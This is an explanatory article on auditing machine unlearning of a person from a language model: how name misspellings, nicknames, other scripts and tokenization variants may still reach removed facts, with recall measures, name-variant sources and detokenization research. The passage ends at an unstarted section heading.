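# Misspellings, nicknames and tokenization variants of a person's name after unlearning

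## What it means to remove a person from a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and the trained model can answer questions about people who appear in that writing. Some of those people would rather it did not. Machine unlearning refers to techniques that change a trained model so that it stops giving out particular information, without changing its other abilities.

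Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to erasure. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, this right can apply to a model as well as to its training data, provided that the model itself contains personal data. But if a public figure asks to be removed from a large model and retraining would cost too much, the developer may in principle refuse. The harder and more typical case, which motivated *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

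Unlearning changes only the model. A chatbot that also uses a search engine or a database will still find the person there, so the developer has to remove the person from those sources separately.

### How a model reads a name

A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines tokens as a model's units of input, usually smaller than words. The set of available tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed once the tokenizer is built.

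A common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. To split new text, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order it learned them, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes, so a given string normally splits the same way every time. This split is the string's canonical tokenization. The same letters can often be split into other valid tokens, and each such split is an alternative tokenization.

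Personal names are often rare, so tokenizers tend to split them into pieces. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits Alejandro into "Ale" and "jandro", and *Improving Robustness in Real-World Neural Machine Translation Engines* (2019) found that names are commonly split into single characters. Merges also apply to exact characters, so a change that a human reader barely notices, such as one wrong letter or a lowercase letter in place of a capital, can produce a quite different sequence of tokens.

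The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the vector at one token takes in information from earlier tokens: at "jandro", for instance, it can pick up what stands at "Ale". The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector and do not overwrite it, so *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) can write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

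*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

The vector at any point on this path is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token of the answer from the most likely ones.

The numbers that govern these steps are the model's weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), about two thirds of them are in the feed-forward parts. No weight stores a person's name. The model has to assemble the name from its pieces, mostly in the early layers (a process called detokenization), before later layers can retrieve facts about the person.

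### Why developers do not simply retrain

During training, each document changes many weights slightly, and later documents change them again. CNIL calls the contribution of any single item diffuse and notes that methods for tracing it are still being researched. The model has no separate entry for a person that a developer could look up and delete.

The clean way to remove a person from a language model would be to retrain it from scratch without that person's documents. Researchers define success by comparison with the model this would produce. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "exact" for methods whose updated models follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones, a much stricter standard than giving the same answers to a list of test questions. Most work on language models has a less strict goal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing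 and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as bringing the model's outputs as close as possible to those of the retrained model.

Cost is the main reason for settling for less than full retraining. Early research on smaller models tried to limit it with techniques such as SISA, which divided the training data into shards so that a deletion required retraining only a part. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) judges even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. *Position* (2026) points out that the original training pipeline, or the records of where each document came from, may also be unavailable.

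CNIL still ranks retraining as the most effective response and suggests that developers retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. The GDPR allows one month to reply, which can be extended by two more. When developers cannot retrain in time, CNIL accepts filters on the system's output, which leave the model itself unchanged. It prefers general rules that catch any kind of personal data, and accepts a blacklist of the people who objected only if such rules aren't possible.

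Unlearning sits between these options. The developer continues to train the finished model for a short while, on a small amount of data and with an altered objective. The examples whose content should go make up the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, holds examples whose content should stay. Most methods then minimize a combined quantity:

*total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss*

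The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss falls as the model gets better on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

The retain set is meant to limit the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) removed facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model, then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model answered correctly. After training on an older corpus with no such questions in its retain set, the models produced by five of the six methods compared gave a wrong answer or gibberish. This loss of knowledge that should have stayed is called over-forgetting.

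Choosing the forget set is hard because the person who asks for removal cannot see what the model has memorized. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete requests by teaching a model ten facts about each of twenty invented authors and then training it to forget only five. Over sixty training steps, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 on the requested facts. On the five omitted facts it fell to 0.624, hardly further than on facts about different authors (0.658), so the omitted facts faded mainly because the whole model was getting worse. The test concerned missing facts rather than missing names and relied on one crude method, but it gives a reason to doubt that forgetting spreads to what the training examples leave out.

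### The main families of method

The oldest approach trains against the forget set. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the correct answers less likely, but without a restraint, the model's general abilities collapse. GradDiff adds normal training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) gives an example less weight as its answer becomes less likely, which slows the collapse.

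Training to refuse pairs the questions in the forget set with replies such as "I do not know the answer". Maini and colleagues used a hundred versions of that reply. This gives the model a definite reply to learn, whereas gradient ascent often leaves it producing nonsense.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's hidden states instead of its answers. At a chosen layer, it pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) treats RMU as the standard example of methods that disturb internal representations.

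A localized edit changes a few chosen weights to new values, which the developer computes from the model's internal state as it processes one wording of a fact. The method is appealing because it leaves most of the model untouched. Researchers disagree about whether each fact is stored in one place. Ren and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge just as well.

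None of this guarantees that the information has left the weights. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, where the knowledge is gone, from suppression, where the model still encodes it but does not output it. They class refusal training and RMU as suppression. Gradient ascent aims at removal, but they find growing evidence that it too may only suppress knowledge. In early tests, Maini and colleagues trained models on 200 invented authors, so they could also build a reference model that never saw the forget set. When they tried to remove two authors, a statistical test could still distinguish the result of every method from the reference model. With larger forget sets, the models that passed the test had become unusable. NPO has since improved on gradient ascent in the same benchmark, according to Xu and colleagues.

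### One name in training, many in use

Whatever the method, the examples usually refer to the person by only one name. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question it wrote for them. *Cortex* (2026) includes an experiment that leaves the weights unchanged and instructs a model to act as if it knew nothing about certain celebrities. Its list gives each celebrity a single name, such as "Confucius" or "Prince Harry, Duke of Sussex".

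Users mistype names, drop capitals, use nicknames and write in their own alphabet. A surface form is any written string that someone uses to name a person. The canonical name is the one standard spelling that the developer received in the request and used to train the removal. Every other surface form for that person is a name variant. The question is whether a removal trained on the canonical name also holds for the variants.

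Yekaterina Zhuravlyova will serve as an example. She is invented, and so is everything about her. Suppose that her removal request and the forget set both use exactly that spelling, while users also write:

- Ekaterina Zhuravleva, another way of putting the same Russian name into Latin letters
- Katya Zhuravlyova, with the usual short form of the first name
- yekaterina zhuravlyova, without capitals
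- Yekatarina Zhuravlyova, with one wrong letter
- Екатерина Журавлёва, the name in Cyrillic script

A reader of Russian would recognize all six forms as one woman's name. The tokenizer produces different tokens for them, and nothing in the forget set connects the other five to the first. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since it reports that questions avoiding the canonical name still recovered traces of people after the model had unlearned them.

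### Three measures of forgetting

To find out whether a model holds data on someone, CNIL recommends that developers query it with a list of carefully selected prompts. Doing this under each surface form, before and after the removal, yields three numbers. Baseline recall is the share of test questions about the person that the model answers correctly under a given form before removal. Residual recall is the same share afterwards. The reduction compares them:

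*baseline recall = correct answers before removal ÷ questions asked*

*residual recall = correct answers after removal ÷ questions asked*

*reduction = 1 − (residual recall ÷ baseline recall)*

A reduction of 1 means no correct answer survives under that form of the name, and 0 means the removal did not change recall. In a made-up example, an auditor asks the model twenty questions about Zhuravlyova. Under the canonical name, the model answers 18 correctly before removal and 1 after, so recall drops from 90% to 5% and the reduction is 0.94. Under "Katya Zhuravlyova", it answers 12 correctly before and 9 after, so recall drops from 60% to 45% and the reduction is 0.25.

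Baseline recall matters as much as the other two. If the model answers no questions under the misspelling "Yekatarina" after removal, that proves little unless it could answer some under that spelling before. If the baseline is zero, the reduction is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A very low baseline makes the reduction unreliable, because a drop from two correct answers to one gives a reduction of 0.50 based on a single question.

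The reduction can vary widely within one removal. Peleg and colleagues report how many of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster a model still reveals, broken down by type of question, not by name. After RMU training on the older corpus, the share of facts revealed by direct questions fell from 92% to 4%, a relative reduction of 0.96. The share for reversed questions, which state the fact and ask for the event, stayed at 100%, a reduction of 0.

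Refusals, wrong answers and gibberish also all count as incorrect in the reduction. A high value shows that the model no longer gives the answers for the forms of the name and the questions that the auditor tried. The value can be the same whether the model has lost the facts or merely suppresses them.

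## Listing the forms of a name and finding which ones reach the facts

The auditor first lists the strings that people write for the person, then finds out which of them lead the model to facts about her. There are hundreds of thousands of possible strings, and the model does not always respond to the ones a human reader would expect.

### Kinds of variant

Variants fall into five kinds, according to what changes in the text and therefore in the tokens.

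| Kind of variant | Example | Effect on the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, diacritics and punctuation | yekaterina zhuravlyova | Merges that need the original character no longer apply |
| Misspelling | Yekatarina Zhuravlyova | The letters around the error regroup, often into more and shorter tokens |
| Short form, nickname, birth name or pseudonym | Katya Zhuravlyova | The tokens of at least one whole word change |
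| Another script or romanization | Екатерина Журавлёва | A new script shares no letters with the canonical name; a new romanization shares most of them |
| Alternative tokenization | Yekaterina Zhuravlyova | The letters stay the same and only the split changes |

Writing Yekaterina Zhuravlyova without capitals changes two characters and can make a tokenizer split both words differently. Writing the novelist J. M. Coetzee as J M Coetzee removes two periods but leaves his surname unchanged. A pseudonym may have nothing in common with the name, as with the DJ David Guetta, who also records as Jack Back.

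Some strings fit two kinds of variant, such as misspelling and romanization. Someone who knows only the spelling Yekaterina may take Ekaterina for a typing error because the first letter is missing, but it is also a correct way to write the Russian name in Latin letters. The difference is useful to the auditor because a Russian speaker can work through the romanizations systematically, while misspellings follow no such system.

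An alternative tokenization of the same text reaches the model only if software supplies the tokens directly. In ordinary typing, though, a name's position can change its tokens. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a surname at the start of a line can have different tokens from the same surname in the middle of a sentence.

### Why the list cannot be complete

Suppose that a user makes exactly one typing error in a word of *n* letters, using only the 26 letters of the English alphabet. They can leave out a letter (*n* ways), swap two neighbouring letters (*n* − 1), replace a letter (26*n*) or insert one at any point, including the two ends (26(*n* + 1)). The total is:

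*n + (n − 1) + 26n + 26(n + 1) = 54n + 25*

This gives 565 errors for "yekaterina" and 619 for "zhuravlyova". The formula overcounts slightly, because it counts some strings twice and includes replacing a letter with itself. Without those cases, 545 and 597 different misspellings remain. One error in each word gives 545 × 597, or about 325,000 forms of the full name, not counting forms that drop a capital or use a nickname such as Katya.

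Alternative tokenizations multiply the number of forms again. "Zhuravlyova" has eleven letters with ten gaps between them, and a tokenization can split the word at any of those gaps, so there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 ways to divide it. The real number is lower because every piece has to be in the model's vocabulary, but each of the 597 misspellings also has its own set of splits.

A mechanical list of single errors includes many strings that nobody will type, but a bigger problem is that it leaves out mistakes people make all the time. Google once published 593 misspellings of "britney spears" that its spelling correction system had caught, by the count in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Searches Spell Britney Spears* (2020). According to Google's description, reproduced in the blog post *Bookmarked Britney Spears spelling correction*, the list included a spelling only if at least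 two users had entered it within three months.

In The Independent's *Brotney or Buttney?*, the most common misspellings of Britney are Brittany (40,134 users), Brittney (36,315) and Britany (24,342). Only Brittney is one change away from Britney. Britany takes two changes and Brittany takes three, so a list of all the single-change errors would omit the most common misspelling. These users probably hadn't mistyped, since they wrote another real first name that sounds much the same.

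The total also depends on when someone counts and what they include. Collins, writing in the New Zealand Herald shortly before Google's 2004 stock market launch, quoted a Google scientist who put the number at 800 so far.

### Where a usable list comes from

The list can start with the person who asks for the removal, since she knows her birth name, married name and nicknames. For a famous person, Wikipedia is probably the best public source. Its redirect pages send a reader who looks up "Nicolas Sarközy" to the article on Nicolas Sarkozy. Editors often label a redirect with the reason for it, such as a misspelling, a birth name, a pseudonym or a missing accent.

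Redirects need sorting because some aren't names for the person. A book's title, for example, may redirect to its author. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) sorted the labels by hand and kept 33 that clearly mark another form of the same name. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, also lists aliases for many of its entries, often in several languages and scripts.

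Neither source covers misspellings well, though Google estimates that one in ten search queries contains one. Names seem especially prone to them. Eleven of the first fifteen entries in Yahoo's list of its most misspelled searches, reprinted by Search Engine Journal, are people's names. Several of the misspellings replace an unusual spelling with a more common one, such as Rachel for Rachael Ray, Barbara for Barbra Streisand and Mendez for Eva Mendes.

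This pattern helps with private individuals, for whom no published counts exist. An auditor can begin with the more common names closest to the person's own, such as Katerina for Yekaterina, and add a sample of single-letter errors. The Pudding (2019), an online magazine, charted more than 600,000 attempts to search for Britney Spears and found that people usually got the first three letters right and made mistakes after that. The data cover only one name, but they suggest putting more of the sampled errors in the middle and at the end of a word.

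### What European regulators count as a name

In the 2014 Google Spain case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of a search for their name. The court didn't specify what it meant by "name", so regulators have had to decide which forms of a name count.

In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment* (2014), the national data protection authorities concluded that the right to delisting covers different versions of a name, including family names and different spellings. They also agreed to consider pseudonyms and nicknames if the person can show a link to their real identity, a condition they did not set for different spellings.

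The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced the Working Party. Its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) confirmed that search engines and authorities can still use the 2014 criteria for requests that rely on the right to object. The European Court of Human Rights quoted the passage on versions and spellings in *Hurbain v. Belgium*. The EDPB's most recent factsheet, *Search engine delisting* (2026), refers to searches for the individual's name but doesn't mention spellings or nicknames.

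None of this binds the developer of a language model. Delisting affects only searches for the name, so the page stays online and people can still find it with other search terms. The Working Party thought that the ruling could extend to intermediaries other than general search engines, but it was writing years before chatbots came into wide use. The guidance is still a sensible minimum for a list of variants: other spellings of the name, the family name on its own, and any nickname or pseudonym that the person can document. A developer could ask for other names on the removal request form.

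### Asking the model for names

The model can add forms to the list. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGE, a method that needs only the person's name, or the name with a short description, and builds the forget set from what the model recalls.

MAGE prompts the model ten times for short factual statements about the person. It extracts the people, places, dates and other items in the replies and scores each by the share of replies that mention it. For famous people, it keeps items that appear in at least 20% of the replies. It then prompts the model to describe how each kept item relates to the person, which brings up further items, and turns the resulting network into questions and answers for the forget set.

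Forget sets made this way worked about as well as those that other researchers had built from Wikipedia. In one test on Llama-2-7b-chat, covering eight famous people, Li and colleagues scored how much of the correct answers the model still produced. NPO training on the MAGE set reduced this score from 0.68 to 0.33, compared with 0.37 for the better of the two Wikipedia-based sets. The MAGE set also caused a good deal of over-forgetting, as the score for related subjects that the model should have remembered fell from 0.69 to 0.40.

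When asked about Taylor Swift, Llama-3-8b-instruct consistently included "Taylor Alison Swift" in its answers, while Llama-2-7b-chat and GPT-4o did not, although all three gave her date of birth. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should generate new forget data for each model. It makes sense to do the same with lists of names, though this is one example from a study that wasn't looking for name variants.

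A form's absence from the replies is only weak evidence that the model doesn't recognize it. GPT-4o may well recognize "Taylor Alison Swift" in a question without ever producing that form itself. Forms that do appear need checking because models make things up. For one fictional author in the TOFU benchmark, MAGE recovered two birth years, 1931 and 1956, and only 1956 was right. Li and colleagues found that false statements in a forget set hardly affected the unlearning, but an error in a list of names could do more harm because the wrong name may belong to somebody else.

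The procedure also takes many queries, averaging about 88 rounds for each famous person and 14 for each invented author. With up to ten queries a round, that is up to about 880 and 140 queries. Private individuals probably take closer to 140, since the model contains less information about them.

### Which forms lead to the facts

A list of names doesn't show which ones reach the facts. Nishida and colleagues studied this in models that had not undergone unlearning. Using their dataset, RedirectQA, they asked models the same factual question under different names for the same subject.

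The facts come from Wikidata, and each consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (J. M. Coetzee, place of birth, Cape Town). The final set has 14,672 facts covering 16 kinds of relation. For each fact, the canonical name is the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, and the variants are one or more redirects to that article. This gives 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and a variant. The question and the correct answer are the same within a pair, so a change in the result comes from the name.

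The researchers sorted the variants into three types, and some variants belong to more than one:

- Alternative names and abbreviations (8,667), such as Stevland Hardaway Judkins for Stevie Wonder
- Spelling variants (4,928), which cover alternative spellings and changes to accents, capitals and punctuation
- Typical errors (2,884), such as Christian Ronaldo for Cristiano Ronaldo

They tested 13 models. Ten had public training data and ranged from about 0.4 to 32 billion parameters; the others were Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt began with 15 solved examples about other relations, all using canonical names. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer, and a pair of questions counted as consistent if the model got both right or both wrong.

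Spelling variants were the most consistent, presumably because the early layers map near-identical spellings to similar representations. Alternative names and abbreviations were the least consistent, and typical errors generally fell in between. Models had particular difficulty with initials but did better with long versions of a name, perhaps because these often contain the familiar one. Larger models tended to be more consistent, though not in every family, and no model was fully consistent. Rewording the questions left the pattern much the same.

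The ranking gives an auditor only a rough order of priority. The dataset is in English, so it doesn't cover Cyrillic spellings. It also includes organizations such as The New York Times, and Nishida and colleagues did not report results for people separately. The strongest models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Most importantly, consistency before a removal doesn't show whether a variant will still reach the facts afterwards. A spelling variant that reaches the same facts as the canonical name might stop reaching them when the canonical name does, or it might become the easiest way around the removal.

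### When the variant works and the canonical name fails

Before building RedirectQA, the researchers ran a pilot with one model, Pythia-12B, on an existing set of questions to which they added redirects. It produced 14,489 pairs:

| | Canonical name: correct | Canonical name: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Variant: correct** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Variant: wrong** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 3,429 pairs, or 23.7%. That figure understates how much the name matters, because the 6,775 pairs the model got wrong under both names count as consistent. Among the 7,714 pairs in which it was right under at least one name, the two names gave different results in 44%.

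When the results differed between the two names, the model usually answered correctly under the canonical name and failed under the variant, as expected. This happened for about 40% of the pairs it answered correctly under the canonical name. The 608 pairs it answered correctly only under the variant matter more for an audit, because testing only the canonical name would miss them. They make up 12% of the correct answers under a variant.

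It is safer for an auditor to write the test questions from an independent source, such as the person's own account, and to ask every question under every form of the name. Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly under the canonical name would discard any facts that it produces only under another name.

Some of the 608 may be lucky guesses. In Nishida and colleagues' example, the model answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but "soccer", the correct answer, when asked about Pepillo II, another name for him. Soccer is a reasonable guess for a player with a Spanish nickname, even without any information about him.

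Two other examples also look like guesses. The model called David Guetta a DJ but Jack Back an actor. It called Stan Coveleski a baseball player, but an actor when his name was misspelled Stan Covaleski. "Actor" may simply be its default answer for a name it doesn't recognize. If so, the model would appear to know a real actor under any misspelling. An auditor can estimate this effect by asking the same questions about a few made-up names and counting how many answers are right by chance.

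### Rare forms can still work

An auditor would save work if they could ignore rarely used forms of a name. To see how well frequency predicts accuracy, Nishida and colleagues studied the ten models with public training data. For Pythia, that data is the Pile, which has about 300 billion tokens. They used software that links names in text to Wikipedia entries to count how often each subject appears under any name and how often it appears under the exact form used in the question.

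For variants in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with the total number of mentions and 0.15 with mentions under that exact form. The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure each count's correlation with accuracy while holding the other constant. The partial correlation was 0.15 for total mentions and only 0.06 for the exact form. For canonical names, the frequency of the exact form added nothing.

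This suggests that a model's knowledge is partly shared between the names of one person. A rare variant can lead to facts that the model learned mostly under another name, so rare variants belong on the list. The relative importance of the exact form and total mentions differs between models. In the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, the exact form mattered more (0.11 against 0.07).

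All of these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis also had to leave out every form the software never found in the training text, and the Pile analysis kept 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name. Many typing errors would be left out. Frequency is therefore a poor substitute for testing each form.

Asking the model directly whether two names refer to the same subject is no better. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B such questions, for example whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times, and mixed in false pairs. Its accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs averaged 52%, hardly better than guessing. It accepted only 31% of the true spelling variants, even though models' answers were more consistent across spelling variants than across any other kind. A newer model trained to follow instructions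 might do better, but an auditor learns more by asking for facts.

### Measuring baseline recall first

Developers should measure baseline recall under every form on the list before the removal begins. They need to keep a copy of the original model for this, because they can't recover the baseline from the changed one. A baseline from a different model isn't a substitute, as the Taylor Swift example suggests.

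An auditor needs to flag any form that also names someone else. The Stanford NLP Group mentions in an online textbook on search that Google treated "brandy spears" as a misspelling of Britney Spears, but some people are called Brandy Spears. To avoid this problem, RedirectQA's creators removed every redirect that matched the English label of another Wikidata entry. The auditor can run the same check and flag the matching forms instead of deleting them. Wikidata has no entry for most private people, though, so a form that passes the check may not be unique.

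In a hypothetical outcome for Zhuravlyova, the model gets two of the same twenty questions right by chance when they are asked about made-up names. The numbers are invented, and so is the athlete who shares her Russian name and writes it Ekaterina Zhuravleva in Latin letters.

| Surface form | Correct before removal, out of 20 | Also names someone else? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yekaterina Zhuravlyova | 18 | Not known | Test |
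| yekaterina zhuravlyova | 17 | Not known | Test |
| Yekatarina Zhuravlyova | 15 | Not known | Test |
| Katya Zhuravlyova | 12 | Not known | Test |
| Ekaterina Zhuravleva | 11 | The athlete | Test with a flag |
| Екатерина Журавлёва | 9 | The athlete | Test with a flag |
| Zhuravlyova | 5 | Anyone with the surname | Test with a flag |
| Katyusha Zhuravlyova | 2 | Not known | Set aside for this model |

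Katyusha, another pet form of the name, scores no better than chance, so its reduction would be meaningless. It still belongs on the list, since another model, or a later version of this one, may recognize it.

Results for the flagged forms are harder to interpret. If the model answers a question about Ekaterina Zhuravleva with the athlete's birthplace, the answer is wrong for the woman who asked for removal and could be mistaken for successful forgetting. The auditor should therefore prefer questions whose answers differ between the two women, and record which woman each reply fits. The flag is also useful to the developer, because training the model to forget everything under that form could erase facts about the athlete.

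## How a model assembles a name from its pieces

Recall tests show which forms of a name elicit the facts, but not whether two forms that both work do so by the same route. If the routes differ, a removal that blocks one may leave the other open.

During detokenization, the model combines the vectors of a name's tokens, mostly in the hidden state of the last token. It uses the resulting vector, called the entity representation, to retrieve what it knows about the person. "Yekaterina Zhuravlyova" and a misspelling of it start from different vectors, and the model may or may not produce similar representations for them a few layers later.

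### Joining the pieces of a word

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues trace the idea of detokenization to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward blocks) that responded to "Libertarian", although their tokenizer had split the word in two. Geva and colleagues reported in 2023 that models build one representation for a subject, such as "Beats Music", in their early layers, and that feed-forward blocks enrich it with associated information. Lad and colleagues made detokenization the first of four stages in their 2024 account of how a model processes text. Feucht and colleagues found, also in 2024, that in the early layers the last token of a multi-token word or multi-word name loses information about the tokens before it, as if a single unit had replaced them.

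Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea on whole vocabularies of ordinary words. They took words that the Llama 2 7B tokenizer keeps as single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each of the model's 32 layers, they checked which vector in the vocabulary was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. Around layer 15, the closest vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

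A model combines the tokens of a word first through attention and then through its feed-forward blocks. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended heavily to the first during the first two or three layers, and then that attention fell by up to 90%. Deleting the few feed-forward updates that carried the whole word reduced the share of words the model recovered from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

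A model that can't assemble a name also has trouble recalling facts about its subject. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked a model for their capitals. Deleting random updates lowered its accuracy from 88% to 74%, while deleting the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%.

### Separating attention from the feed-forward block

Those experiments show that both parts matter, but not what each contributes. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two contributions. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps whole and gave each word to the model as a single token and in versions split in two. At layer 30, near the end of the model, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the whole word. They call this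 score canonicity. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Some splits work much better than others. Splitting "folder" into "fo" and "lder" gives a canonicity of 0.94, while splitting "food" into "fo" and "od" gives only 0.51. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words like "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues with "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

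Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones in two ways. In 6,409 pairs the two words share the last piece, as "po|or" (0.91) and "err|or" (0.48) do. In 6,254 pairs they share the first piece, as "folder" and "food" do. For each pair they ran the model on both words, copied the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, and let the failed run continue. This technique is called activation patching. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the word from the successful run:

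*gap closed = (similarity after copying − similarity before) ÷ (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)*

When the words share the last piece, any difference at that position must come from the first piece, and only through attention. Copying the attention output at Layer 1 raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run, which closes 53% of the gap. (Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so Layer 1 is the model's second layer.) The model then processes "error" partly as if it were "poor".

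When the words share the first piece, attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs, so copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the Layer 1 feed-forward block closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the last piece. As a control, copying the same outputs from unrelated words closed 8% of the gap in the attention test and 12% in the feed-forward test.

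Each attention head separately determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and the signal from attention comes mostly from three heads. The cosine similarity between their output and the vector of the whole word is only about 0.05, so the signal does not yet contain the finished word. The feed-forward block then does most of the composing. Deleting its Layer 1 output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

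Researchers disagree about how the block does this. Kaplan and colleagues think that feed-forward blocks retrieve a stored word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the block's output between zero and four times its normal strength and saw canonicity rise smoothly to its normal value and then decline. Because they found no threshold, they reject the idea of a discrete lookup. For a misspelled name such as "Yekatarina", a lookup would either retrieve the entry for the correct name or fail, while a continuous process could produce a partial match. The scaling test doesn't show which happens, because it varied the strength of the block's output and not the spelling of its input.

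### Longer words and other models

Most unusual names have more than two pieces. Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six and found that the middle pieces act as relays, passing information from the first piece to the last. Each relay works within a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position. The relays partly substitute for each other, so each extra piece adds less difficulty than the one before. Llama 2 7B closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for words in two pieces and by Layer 6 for words in six.

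The position of the difference also matters. The model reached the 80% mark at Layer 5 when two three-piece words differed in the first piece, and at Layer 3 when they differed only in the middle piece. If names behave the same way, an error at the start of a surname affects more layers than an error near its end.

The researchers repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in all of them, but at different depths. For five of the models, the first layer that closed at least 80% of the gap was:

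| Model | Layers in total | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The difference follows how each model represents token order. Llama and Gemma use rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. GPT-2 and OPT learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but haven't tested, that these models need more layers because they have to compute the distance first. BLOOM uses a different distance-based scheme and falls in between, but it needs more than half of its layers for words in four pieces. An unfamiliar model may therefore assemble a name later than its early layers.

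### Names that were never one token

Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer can represent as a single token, because their score is calculated using the whole word as a reference. "Zhuravlyova" and most other rare surnames almost certainly have no such token in any of these vocabularies. The researchers acknowledge that proper names are among the words for which detokenization arguably matters most, and that whether their mechanism applies to such words is an open question.

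Kaplan and colleagues tested words that always take several tokens. They inserted the hidden state of each word's last token, as a single vector, into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote the original word. Llama 2 7B did so for 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer. Each of the other 22.6% may be a word that the model never combines into a unit, or one whose vector it can't repeat on demand. The words came from Wikipedia text, which contains plenty of names, but the results don't separate names from other words.

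In another test that needs no reference vector, they compared 10,000 real multi-token words with nonsense words made by shuffling the tokens of real ones. A simple classifier given the last token's hidden state at layer 13 told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 61% when given the second-to-last token's hidden state, which suggests that the model recognizes the word at its last token.

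Failures of assembly might be directly detectable. Busigin and Pinter averaged the early hidden states of successful splits and of failed ones, and used the difference between the averages to score new splits. In Llama 2 7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 would be guessing. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

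Those figures somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. Auditors who used it on surnames would also be testing a kind of word it was not trained on.

### Repairing a misspelling

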